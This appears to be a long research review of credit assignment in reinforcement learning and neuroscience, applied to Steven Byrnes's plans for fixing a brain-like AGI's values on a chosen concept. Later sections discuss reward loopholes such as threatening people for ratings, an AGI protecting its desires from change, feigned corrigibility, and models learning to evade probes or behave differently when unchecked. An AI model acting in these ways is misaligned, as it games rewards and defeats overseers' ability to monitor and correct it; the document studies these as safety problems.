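∂V/∂θ = w₁·∂φ₁/∂θ + w₂·∂φ₂/∂θ + …

The error reaches each feature through that feature's weight, so a feature that already contributes a lot to the value estimate changes a lot, and one whose weight is zero doesn't change at first. If the network uses eligibility traces, they record past gradients instead of past activity.

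Small early differences can therefore grow. Suppose each feature reaches the value estimate through two weights in a row, so its contribution is their product. Praise starts with two weights of 0.2 and contributes 0.04, while helping starts with two weights of 0.1 and contributes 0.01. Each weight grows in proportion to the other weight in its pair, so with small steps all four grow by the same factor. Praise's contribution stays four times as large as helping's, and the two settle at 0.8 and 0.2. A linear value function that started with the same contributions would finish at about 0.52 and 0.48.

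The linear rule divides credit among a fixed set of features, but in a deep network the features can change as the agent learns. If helping and praise always occur together in training, the network can come to represent both with one unit, leaving no separate weight for helping. A feature that responded to helping before training may respond to something broader afterwards.

### Byrnes's account of a brain-like AGI

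Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, has proposed an account of how such a system would develop motivations. It relies on a division of the brain into two parts, which he describes in *Two subsystems*, a post last revised in January 2026. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes holds that it learns from scratch, like a network with random initial weights or a memory that starts out empty. The Steering Subsystem is hardwired, and it issues rewards and triggers innate reactions. He expects a brain-like AGI to have both parts, with human designers writing the Steering Subsystem.

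The learned part builds a model of the world out of concepts, and a thought is a combination of active concepts. The hardwired part cannot interpret a concept such as "taxes" or "painting". Byrnes therefore proposes a set of learned predictors between the two, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes the current thought as input and predicts something relevant to the hardwired part, such as a sweet taste, pain, or how good or bad the thought is overall. The hardwired part uses these predictions to keep or drop the thought, and it supplies the signals that correct the predictors when they are wrong.

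Byrnes illustrates this with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. When he takes a bite, the innate response to sugar produces a signal, and the predictors learn to connect that signal with his concept of himself eating this cake. Afterwards, the thought of eating it seems attractive, so he plans to get some, for example by dropping hints to his family before his birthday. An innate response to taste alone has thus led to a desire for a particular cake, a concept that no gene could have specified.

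Byrnes proposes, as a first approximation, that credit goes to whatever thought is active when the signal arrives. The linear update would do the same if its features were concepts, except that in his model each predictor has its own error and weights. One bite can therefore attach several kinds of prediction to the same concept.

On this account, value depends on how the agent thinks about what it is doing. Byrnes notes that "going to the gym" and "going to the gym to get fit" can describe the same movements but differ in appeal. Value can also spread to earlier steps in a plan. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out only to check Twitter. Later he found himself reaching for it without knowing why. His explanation is that the reaching had acquired value of its own. This resembles the case in which praise follows helping.

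Knowing what caused a reward isn't enough to direct credit to that cause. Byrnes believes, from reading, that cocaine produces intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent. He infers that the predictors learn strongly from feelings a person has had and only weakly from what the person has read. If so, an agent could understand that it was rewarded for helping and still attach the value to praise.

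He also gives an example of misplaced credit from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. She felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought they were a sign of love, then discovered that evening that she was coming down with the flu.

### Four qualifications

One of Byrnes's qualifications to the rule is that a predictor can only credit concepts it receives as input. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive signals about taste but not sound. In the helping-and-praise example, a predictor that received only "helping someone" would give it the full weight of 1.

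Which thought receives the credit also depends on when the brain assigns it. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television programme, when somebody punches him in the back. If credit went immediately to whatever he was thinking about, he would afterwards expect back pain whenhe thought of the programme. He believes the brain mostly avoids this by shifting attention to the pain and its likely cause before it assigns credit, which requires a delay long enough for a new thought to form. Some of the credit may still go to the programme. Over longer delays, some neurons may stay marked for later credit. Byrnes cites Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), who studied neurons in the taste cortex that enter a special chemical state for several hours after they fire.

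The first concept to predict the signal well also tends to keep its credit. Once its predictions are accurate, no error remains, so no other concept can gain credit. Byrnes relates this to blocking.

He argues that a thinker can influence its own credit assignment but can't control it directly. For example, he once cried when his boss shouted at him, although he badly wanted not to, but he can bring on tears, at least a little, by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. Someone who wanted to start liking a thing they hated might do so by thinking the right thoughts at the right times. He expects this to be easier for an AGI that could edit its own predictors. The incentive to influence credit assignment exists because the learned part searches for thoughts that the predictors rate highly, and a thought that distorts the ratings would also score well.

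The Thought Assessors and the rule for crediting them are hypotheses. Byrnes supports them partly with neuroscience and partly with introspection, and his smartphone and cocaine examples are personal anecdotes. Blocking and the rats' selective learning about taste and sound are experimental findings, but other accounts of the brain can also explain them. Experiments on dopamine, food poisoning and human choice test parts of the hypotheses more directly.

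### Dopamine as the TD error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a small group of midbrain neurons releases across large areas of the brain. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the activity of these neurons in monkeys closely matched the TD error. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, fired less when an expected reward did not arrive, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward came.

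A widely broadcast error would fit the linear update well. Every connection would receive the same δ, and its own recent activity would determine how much it changed.

Schultz's *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) describes a stricter test based on blocking. After monkeys had fully learned one cue, the experimenters added a second. When the second cue later appeared alone without a reward, the dopamine neurons did not respond, so the monkeys had not been expecting one. When a reward followed the cue, the neurons fired strongly. A helping feature with a weight of zero would give the same pattern of prediction errors, 0 without a reward and +1 with one.

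Other experimenters have changed the signal instead of recording it. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats then learned about the cue that would otherwise have been blocked. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (2021) describes a test of second-order conditioning by Maes and colleagues. Their rats first learned that a tone predicted food. The experimenters then played the tone after a light and suppressed the dopamine neurons at the transition from light to tone. The light was later less effective at making the rats look for food. The TD account predicts this result if the start of the tone normally produces an error that gives the light its value.

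It is less clear what that error changes. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which rats given artificial bursts of dopamine learned to associate the cues before the bursts with the events that followed, including events that had no value. The bursts did not add value to the cues themselves. If the brain treats helping and praise in this way, the burst strengthens a link from helping to praise, and helping is worth only as much as praise is currently worth. An agent that stopped caring about praise would immediately lose interest in helping, whereas a stored weight on helping would decline only as new errors arrived.

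Dudhabhate and Costa describe further exceptions to the TD pattern. Many dopamine neurons do not follow it, and those that do project mainly to the ventral striatum. Even there, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the standard theory does not predict. A modified value function, in which value rises more and more steeply near the goal, can explain this.

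Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, studied how dopamine credit spreads across an animal's movements. According to the Allen Institute's account, the mice wore wireless sensors, and a program sorted their movements into types as they happened. Whenever a mouse performed a chosen target action, the experimenters stimulated its dopamine neurons with light. At first the mice did more of the target action, similar actions, and whatever they had been doing in the few seconds before the stimulation. Dissimilar actions quickly became rarer. With further training, the mice concentrated on the exact action that triggered the dopamine. When the target was a sequence, they learned more slowly if its actions were further apart.

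The linear update produces a similar pattern. Suppose the target action and a similar action share one feature and each have one of their own. The first reward for the target raises the shared feature and the target's own feature equally, so the similar action gains half as much value as the target. But the similar action brings no reward when the agent tries it. The shared feature settles at 1/3, the target's own feature at 2/3 and the similar action's own feature at −1/3. The target then has a value of 1 and the similar action a value of 0. The agent can correct its overly broad initial credit because it sometimes performs one action without the other.

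### Learning backwards from the reward

A rival theory holds that animals learn by looking back from a reward to see what came before it. The best-known version is ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency of causal relations". *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) explains that the animal first learns how often a cue c comes before a reward r, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often the reward follows the cue:

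p(r | c) = p(c | r) · p(r) / p(c)

Hindsight credit assignment uses the same kind of reversal. Suppose an agent is rewarded on 10 occasions out of 100, and helps someone on 30 occasions, including 9 of the 10 that bring a reward. Helping came before 90 per cent of the rewards, but the formula gives 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.3, so reward follows helping only 30 per cent of the time. If praise occurs on 10 occasions and also precedes 9 of the rewards, reward follows praise 90 per cent of the time.

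In ANCCR, the animal calculates this by subtracting the average level of a cue's eligibility trace from its average level at rewards. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) gives the equations. A light that is always on gets no credit, because its trace is no higher at rewards than at other times. The trace also fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. In this theory, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarises it, dopamine signals an event's causal association with reward, not a prediction error.

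ANCCR predicts that an animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rarer. The animal updates p(c | r) only when a reward arrives, but it updates the ratio p(r)/p(c) continuously. Both must cover the same stretch of experience, so if rewards come ten times less often, each one must count for ten times as much. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports this proportional scaling in experiments. A TD learner with a fixed step size would not show it.

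One test in this continuing dispute adds rewards that the cue doesn't predict, which weakens an animal's response to the cue. Qian and colleagues found that the response weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue announced them. They took this as evidence for forward prediction, because a backward-looking learner would find in both cases that the original cue precedes a smaller share of the rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same. The second cue would then help to preserve the first cue's association with the reward, so ANCCR could explain the result too.

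The two theories differ in when and how the brain learns, but neither provides a way to distinguish two features that always occur together. If helping and praise always occurred together, they would have the same frequency, the same trace and the same rate of reward, so any preference between them would have to come from another factor, such as a difference in how noticeable they are.

### Illness half an hour after a meal

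Most dopamine experiments involve delays of seconds, but animals can learn from food poisoning hours after they eat. An ordinary eligibility trace explains this poorly. If a trace lost 10 per cent of its strength every second, almost nothing would remain after 30 minutes. To keep half its strength for that long, it would have to lose only about 0.04 per cent per second, and everything else the animal did in the meantime would also be eligible for credit.

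Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how mice solve this problem. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some and familiar to others from the previous four days. Thirty minutes later, an injection of lithium chloride made them ill. Two days later, the mice were given a choice between the drink and water. Those that had first tasted the drink on the day they became ill strongly avoided it, while the others still preferred it.

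The linear update doesn't explain this difference. Neither flavour predicted the illness beforehand, so both would receive the same update. Familiar things seem harder to credit even when they have never predicted anything, and the Rescorla–Wagner model doesn't explain this effect either.

Zimmerman and colleagues then recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of the neurons, compared with 11 per cent for water and, in a separate experiment, 17 per cent for a familiar flavour. The team considered three ways the brain might link the flavour to the illness. The flavour neurons could stay active until the illness, the illness could reactivate them, or it could activate other neurons that later joined the memory.

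The recordings supported reactivation. Almost all the neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking. Half an hour later, the researchers used light to stimulate CGRP neurons, which are brainstem neurons that signal illness. Each burst of stimulation reactivated the neurons that had responded to the new flavour but had little effect on those that had responded to water. Illness from lithium chloride did the same. In mice without CGRP neurons, illness no longer reactivated the flavour neurons selectively, and the mice learned less well. After conditioning, the flavour neurons that the stimulation had activated most strongly showed a larger response to the drink than before.

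These results suggest how Byrnes's simple rule could work over a long delay. The flavour's representation is no longer active when the animal falls ill, but the illness reactivates it, and it can then receive the credit. Temporal value transport also sends credit to an earlier moment, but the agent's own memory lookup triggers the transfer.

The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. Removing the CGRP neurons removes much of the illness signal along with the reactivation, so it doesn't show that the reactivation itself causes the learning. The brain also needs a way to mark the right neurons in advance. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours, but not familiar ones, strongly raised the activity of the enzyme PKA for tens of seconds. They propose that PKA's longer-lasting effects act as a chemical eligibility trace. They leave open how well the process picks out one new flavour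 from several in the same meal, which is the question that matters most for choosing among concepts.

The illness neurons may also be needed while the animal drinks. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (2025) reports that silencing CGRP neurons only during drinking also prevented the aversion. One group of these neurons responds to drinking and another to illness, and the animal seems to need both to learn the aversion.

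### Recalling the choice when the outcome arrives

People, too, may bring an earlier event back to mind when they learn its result. Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 people during a game in *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*. On each turn, a player chose one of two abstract shapes, and each shape led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. The points offered for each card changed at random every turn, so a running average of past winnings was of little use, and players had to learn which shape led to which card.

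In the direct version, players saw the result of a choice after a delay. In the indirect version, they made another choice before seeing the result of the first. A message told them whether the result came from their latest choice or the previous one. Players mostly credited the correct choice in both versions, though less precisely in the indirect one.

The researchers trained a classifier to identify which shape had caused a result from brain activity at the moment the result appeared. In the direct version, this worked in the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, and in the right hippocampus, which is important for memory. The same areas on the opposite sides fell just short of statistical significance. Earlier work suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex matters for the learning itself. Walton and colleagues found that macaques with damage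 to this region spread credit to choices that had not caused the outcome.

In the indirect version, which is the harder test, the classifier could not identify the causal choice in any brain region. It could identify the newer choice, whose result was still to come, from activity in the right frontal pole. Witkowski and colleagues found that the clearer the signal for this newer choice was, the clearer the trace of the causal choice was in the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus when the causal choice's result appeared. They conclude that the brain recalls the causal choice in both versions, but for the indirect version their evidence is a correlation between two signals, one of which was not detectable on its own.

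The experiment also leaves out much of the credit assignment problem, because the message told players which choice to credit. It suggests that the brain can recall a cause it already knows, but doesn't show how the brain would find an unknown one, or whether the credit went to the whole shape or to a feature such as a curve or corner.

### Concepts that are active together

Methods that assign credit to moments can separate two concepts only when the concepts are active at different times. Suppose again that helping comes five steps before praise, and that the reward of 1 follows whenever the agent has helped. A perfect reward redistribution gives the agent the reward when it helps and nothing when the praise arrives. Even one-step TD learning then sets the weight of helping to 1 and leaves the weight of praise at 0.

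If helping and praise occur at the same moment, the reward is already at the right step, so redistributing it across steps doesn't change how credit is split between them. Hindsight methods have the same problem, because the outcome is equally good evidence for both.

Moving the reward to the moment of helping doesn't assign credit only to the concept of helping either, because the agent may also be in a kitchen, talking to a friend and feeling useful. If these four features are equally active and the agent has no earlier learning, helping receives a weight of only 0.25. More accurate timing leaves fewer candidate features, but how they share the credit depends on how active each one is, what the agent already predicts, which features the value function receives as input, and whether the agent ever encounters one of them without the others.

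## Whether credit can be placed on a chosen concept

Suppose a designer wants an agent to value helping people, not being praised for it. If the two always occur together, the rewards can't determine which one gains value, so the designer has to intervene in how the agent learns. There are five main ways to try:

1. Time the reward so that it arrives while "helping" is active and "praise" is not.
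2. Reactivate "helping" at the moment when the reward arrives.
3. Let only the weights or inputs for "helping" learn from the reward.
4. Measure how active "helping" is inside the agent, and use the measurement as the reward.
5. Write the value of "helping" into the value function directly.

### What each approach needs

All four families of credit assignment methods already control the timing of credit. Return decomposition is the most natural starting point because it replaces the original rewards with new ones that a designer could place. If praise comes five steps after the agent helps, the designer can give the reward at the moment of helping. Other concepts active at that moment still share the credit, so the designer also has to vary the setting. For example, the agent could get a reward for helping in kitchens and offices but nothing for standing in a kitchen without helping. A linear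 value function would then put all the value on helping.

Reactivation resembles temporal value transport (TVT), in which a memory lookup determines which earlier moment gets the credit. A designer might show the agent a recording of its helpful act just before giving the reward. But TVT credits the whole remembered moment, and the concept "praise" may also be active when the reward arrives. If the recording makes "helping" twice as active as "praise", a reward of 1 gives the two concepts weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Illness seems to reactivate a flavour in mice more selectively than the recording reactivates "helping" in this example.

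To restrict learning to one concept, the designer can add a mask mᵢ to the linear rule:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α·mᵢ·δₜ·zᵢ

The mask is 1 for "helping" and 0 for every other feature, so only the weight on "helping" can change. TD(λ) suits this approach because it can keep a separate trace for each feature. The designer could also combine the mask with any of the other families, because the mask applies only after a method has calculated the error. Alternatively, the designer could make "helping" the value function's only input.

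Rewarding the concept's activation requires a detector, such as a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity. The designer doesn't need a credit assignment method to single out the concept, because the reward already depends on it. The agent may still need such a method to learn which earlier actions led to the activation.

Setting the value directly requires no learning from rewards. In the linear example, the designer sets the weight on helping to 1 and the weight on praise to 0.

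| Approach | Methods it could build on | What the designer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Time the reward | All four families, especially return decomposition | Make the concept active without its rivals |
| Reactivate the concept | Temporal value transport | Trigger the concept on demand |
| Restrict what learns | TD(λ) most directly, or any of the others | Find the concept's weights and block the rest |
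| Reward its activation | None needed to choose the concept | Build a detector that stays accurate |
| Write in the value | None | Find the concept and edit the value function |

### Byrnes's "mediocre" plan

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes proposed writing in the value. He doesn't see strong grounds for expecting the plan to succeed or to fail, but it is roughly what he would try if somebody published the algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow.

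Byrnes introduces the idea with an analogy in which the person you admire most tells you the moon is wonderful, and you become devoted to it. You might collect moon-themed cards, volunteer as an astronaut, and oppose anyone who planned to blow the moon up. In his account, your brain has given the concept "moon" a high value, and any thought that contains the concept takes on some of that value. He models a thought's value as roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. If the moon is worth 10, a poster is worth 0, and both count equally, the thought of a moon poster is worth 5.

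The plan does the same to an AGI with the concept "human flourishing":

1. Train the AGI until it understands what people mean by "human flourishing".
2. Find the pattern of neural activity that stands for the concept.
3. Edit the value function so that this pattern has an extremely high value, and perhaps set every other value to zero.

The AGI would then judge its plans by how well they fit its concept of human flourishing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes writes that the designer would either switch off later updates to the AGI's desires or, more realistically, limit them so that flourishing never loses its value to the AGI and nothing else becomes nearly as valuable.

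Setting all other values to zero could make the AGI incompetent. For example, it might neglect to recharge its battery. Byrnes points out that it could still find the combined thought "recharge, and so help humans flourish" appealing, but he doubts that a real agent could plan everything this way. He would therefore let useful habits regain some value as the AGI learned that they served flourishing. The AGI might later decide to pursue those habits for their own sake, but he hopes it won't, because a habit that gains value from serving a goal should end up with less value than the goal.

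All five approaches, including this plan, depend on some version of the following premises:

1. The agent has the concept and represents it separately from similar ones.
2. The designer can find the concept or trigger it.
3. The designer can confine the change in value to that concept.
4. The value stays there as the agent continues to learn.
5. An agent that values the concept behaves as the designer intended.

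### Whether the concept is separate

Byrnes expects an AGI that has seen a lot of human language to have a concept of human flourishing, since it has to understand those words. One commenter cited research suggesting that even current models could learn such abstract concepts from text. But an agent can understand a concept without having a separate part that represents it.

Suppose the value function is a weighted sum of the agent's activity. "Helping" and "praise" are patterns of activity with length 1, and their overlap c is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the designer uses the helping pattern as the weights, helping has a value of 1 and praise has a value of c. If c is 0.6, praise has a value of 0.6 even if it has never been rewarded.

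The designer can correct for this by subtracting part of the praise pattern:

w = (helping − c·praise) / (1 − c²)

This gives helping a value of 1 and praise a value of 0. But the length of the weight list is now 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 when the overlap c is 0.6 and about 7 when it is 0.99. Small random changes in the agent's activity therefore change the value much more when the concepts are very similar. If the patterns are identical, no set of weights can give them different values.

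A designer might instead train the network to keep concepts apart from the start. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this. During backpropagation, the method multiplies the gradients on chosen connections by numbers that depend on the training example. A 1 lets the example change the parameters behind that connection, and a 0 prevents it. The method doesn't change how the network calculates its output.

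In one test, researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 into one half of the code and 5 to 9 into the other, and penalized the network for using many numbers at once. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by default, because a code learned from only one set of digits also works well for the other.

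Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the training signal through only one of the many numbers that the model's middle layers pass to one another. Increasing that number after training made the model write about California. The words most closely linked to the number also included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, although the researchers had not routed the signal for those words through it. This effect, which they call absorption, helps when a designer has labelled only some examples of a concept, but it could be a drawback when the aim is to exclude a closely related concept, such as praise.

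### Finding the right pattern

Byrnes suggests finding the AGI's concept of "human flourishing" by playing it videos and seeing which neurons are active when somebody says those words. He admits that the neurons might instead stand for "a person saying the words", so he would study when they fire and what they connect to before editing anything. The AGI would also have to understand that videos aren't real, which might require some training in a robot body.

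A detector can have the same problem as a value function. Suppose the designer trains a linear detector on clips in which people help and receive praise, labelled 1, and clips with neither, labelled 0. If the detector's weights start at zero and the two concepts are equally active, it gives each a weight of 0.5. Adding clips of unpraised help, labelled 1, and undeserved praise, labelled 0, changes the weights to 1 for help and 0 for praise. Collecting such clips may be easier than arranging the same variety in the agent's own rewards.

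Some concepts are harder to find than others. One alternative target Byrnes considers is "I am being corrigible and helpful", where "corrigible" means willing to accept correction. To find this pattern, the designer would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, but it would act the same way if it were pretending. He also rejects "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea of what humanity would want after ideal reflection, because he can't tell which real situations would match it. People can, by contrast, recognise at least some examples of human flourishing.

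Finding the pattern also doesn't show how the agent uses it. According to *Features as Rewards* (2026), if a probe, a simple detector of this kind, works across contexts, that is evidence that the network's activity contains information about the concept. The value function might still rely on a different pattern when it judges a plan.

### Confining the change

Reinforcement learning can strengthen features that the designer doesn't care about. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features in a language model during training and looked for those whose average activity closely followed the reward. The features that grew stronger were mostly paragraph breaks, new lines, formatting marks and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One paragraph-break feature had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward.

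The model's test scores showed a similar pattern. After GRPO training on school mathematics, accuracy on a different set of problems rose by 13 percentage points under strict scoring but only 3 under lenient scoring. The paper concludes that mainly the answer format carried over. The correlations show how features other than mathematical skill can rise with the reward, but they don't show that paragraph breaks caused the rewards or that the model valued them.

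Freezing the weight on one rival concept may not be enough to confine credit to helping. Suppose the reward depends on praise, and the designer freezes the weight on praise at zero. If people always smile when they praise the agent, the credit can go to smiling instead. The designer would have to freeze the weight on smiling too, along with the weights on anything else that accompanies praise. In a linear value function, training only the weight on helping avoids this problem.

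It doesn't solve the problem in a deep network if the earlier layers keep learning, because the error still reaches them through the weight on the helping feature. Suppose the agent receives praise and a reward without helping anyone. The error is positive, and the network can reduce it by making the helping feature respond to praise. The feature would then no longer stand for helping, though the weight would still be on it. Freezing the earlier layers would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from refining its concept of helping through those layers.

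Another option is concept ablation, in which the designer removes the unwanted concept's activity during training so that it can't receive credit. This leaves the wanted concept intact when the two patterns don't overlap. If the helping and praise patterns have an overlap of 0.6, removing the praise pattern also removes part of the helping pattern and reduces its length from 1 to 0.8.

Cloud and colleagues tested how well gradient routing confines knowledge in a language model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology into 80 units in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those units. The model's error initially rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the deleted units had also supported ordinary language. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 on virology text and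 0.03 on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words barely changed the virology result, so the routing had affected virology more broadly.

Their reinforcement learning experiment is closer to the present question. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost, and an episode ended when it reached either one or after 32 steps. The aim was to train the agent to reach the diamond and avoid the ghost. But the supervisor could tell which one the agent had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see in advance which squares the supervisor could check.

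The policy network had one module for the diamond, another for the ghost, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the supervisor could check the result, the training update changed only one of the two modules, the one for the object the agent reached, and trained the gate to select it. Other episodes produced ordinary updates. After training, the experimenters steered the agent by using only the diamond module.

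With checks on 5 per cent of squares, this agent performed about as well as agents trained by the comparison methods with six times as much checking. It still had some success at 1 per cent. One comparison agent received −1 for reaching a ghost that the supervisor could check and +1 for reaching any other end square. It learned to avoid the ghost when the supervisor could check and to seek nearby ghosts otherwise. Gradient routing kept the two behaviours separate even though most episodes used ordinary updates.

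This experiment confined behaviours within a policy, not a value within a value function. Cloud and colleagues built separate modules for the two behaviours and trained the network with REINFORCE. They acknowledge that the setting was very simple, that results depend on the choice of data and routes, and that the method works only if the policy still behaves coherently after part of it is removed.

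### Keeping the credit there

Later rewards can also undo the designer's choice. Suppose helping and praise sometimes occur separately. Out of every 12 occasions, the agent helps on 10, and people praise it on 8 of those. On the 2 occasions when it doesn't help, they praise it anyway. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it is praised, and nothing otherwise.

The designer freezes the weight on praise at zero. The weight on helping then settles at 0.8, the average reward when the agent helps. The estimate is 0.2 too low for praised help and 0.8 too high for unpraised help. For praise without help, it is 1 too low, and further training can't correct this because the only weight that applies is frozen.

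The designer now has an agent that values unpraised help at 0.8 and undeserved praise at zero. But these values predict the rewards poorly, so the agent's learning rule will change them as soon as it can. If the designer unfreezes praise's weight and the step size is 0.1, the weights change on average as follows:

| Occasions after unfreezing | Weight of helping | Weight of praise |
|---|---|---|
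| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Praise gains value because it always comes with a reward. The reward estimate for helping then becomes too high, so helping loses value. The weights end at 0 for helping and 1 for praise, which predict every reward exactly. Redistributing the rewards without changing the best policy doesn't prevent this, because seeking praise remains the best way to earn reward.

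The designer could instead freeze the value of helping at 0.8 and let learning adjust the value of praise. Praise then settles at 0.36, so helping remains more valuable. This resembles Byrnes's proposal to stop the chosen value from fading, although he would also limit the other values.

The outcome is different if helping and praise always occur together. Suppose the designer gives helping a weight of 1 and praise a weight of 0, and the reward is 1 each time they occur. Helping then blocks praise from gaining value. The designer's choice can last as long as the rewards don't distinguish the two concepts. If helping and praise later occur separately, the choice still lasts if the reward follows helping, but not if it follows praise.

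### Updating desires too little or too much

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a general form of this problem. Byrnes imagines a brain-like AGI with two learning algorithms. One learns how the world works, and the other updates the AGI's desires to fit the reward, a process he calls "sculpting". The longer sculpting continues, the better the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes.

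If human approval is part of the reward, for example, an AGI might learn to threaten people's families to get good ratings. Byrnes calls it "over-sculpting" when desires are updated so much that they follow such loopholes in the reward. Stopping the updates avoids this but may leave the AGI with desires that are crude, accidental or unsuited to new situations, which he calls "under-sculpting". In the helping-and-praise example, freezing the value of praise keeps it where the designer set it, until unfreezing lets the reward change it.

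Byrnes doubts that a designer could simply stop all desire updates at the right moment. Stopping them would work if the agent learned the intended desire before the loophole. But he expects an agent to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught immediately affects other people's behaviour. The desire would then be wrong from the first update.

He therefore favours limits that depend on the situation, and suggests that human compassion may work this way. On his hypothesis, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present. When they are absent, this learned predictor keeps working but stops updating. A person can then feel bad about hurting an absent friend without gradually learning that hurting friends is acceptable when they are absent.

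An AGI might also protect its own desires. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants, or even alter its own learning code. Protecting its desires would help if the designer had already given it the right one, but would make a wrong one harder to correct. Which desires it preserved could depend on the order it learned them in, just as the first concept to predict a reward can block another.

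*Reward Function Design* (2025) explains why learned caution may fade if the reward doesn't support it. Suppose an innate reaction punishes an animal for seeing a spider but can't detect a spider that is out of sight. The animal may at first fear the hidden spider because it resembles the visible one. But closing its eyes stops the punishment, so it eventually learns that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this because a learned predictor can also trigger the punishment. The thought of a hidden spider then keeps feeling bad, which keeps training the value function to assign it a low value.

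### Rewarding a detector

A designer could copy this arrangement by training a detector for "human flourishing" and rewarding the AGI whenever a thought activates it. In a version Byrnes has sketched, the AGI watches videos, and people label the moments that show human flourishing or in which someone says the phrase. The detector is trained on these labels and supplies the reward after deployment.

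Byrnes called this a lousy method with a more than zero chance of working if somebody developed it much further. A commenter objected that the detector wouldn't generalise well and that people couldn't check it once the AGI became more intelligent. Byrnes replied that people would label only the videos, not the AGI's plans. He agreed that they couldn't tell whether the detector was generalising wrongly, and he feared that tools for reading an AGI's plans would not be good enough.

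Rewarding activation gives the agent a continuing reason to value the concept, but the reward comes from the detector rather than the concept. If the detector's weights are 0.8 for helping and 0.2 for praise, undeserved praise still earns 0.2. An agent that can search through many thoughts may find others that strongly activate the detector but have little to do with helping.

*Features as Rewards* uses such detectors to reward a language model. It trains probes on labelled examples to read a model's internal features, then uses the probes' scores to train a "student" to make factually correct claims. The probes are deliberately simple, which limits the patterns they can learn, and they use features the original model already has. This is close to Byrnes's detector proposal because a measured internal concept supplies the reward. But the aim is to make the student's outputs accurate, and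 a student could make accurate claims without "truth" gaining value in a separate value function.

Training a model against a detector might also teach it to evade the detector. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested this on a one-billion-parameter language model. One training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. New probes could still detect toxicity with high accuracy after DPO when probes had supplied the preferences, but detection became much worse when an ordinary classifier had supplied them.

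The result was less favourable for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. When the model was trained on toxic text, adding a probe-based penalty slightly reduced the rise in toxicity, but it did no better than the comparison methods, and the model still partly evaded the probes. Using several probes helped only a little. With both training methods, probes retrained afterwards recovered high accuracy, so a linear detector could still find information about toxicity in the model.

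Whether a detector degrades therefore depends on the training method. Retraining the detector can help, but a designer who uses it for rewards would need to notice the degradation before the agent had learned much from incorrect rewards. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tested a small model and a behaviour that is easy to recognise from text alone. It didn't train an agent to seek a concept over many steps, so it is limited evidence about an AGI that could search for ways to activate its detector.

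### From a valued concept to behaviour

Even a value that stays attached to the right concept might not produce the intended behaviour. Byrnes describes "human flourishing" as a loose bundle of associations and doesn't know how an AGI that valued it would act. For example, the AGI might prevent people from changing themselves into "transhumans" because their lives would no longer match its idea of human flourishing.

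He is less worried that the AGI would deceive itself into believing that humans were flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because they would judge that plan by their present love of the real moon. An AGI that valued human flourishing should reject self-deception for the same reason.

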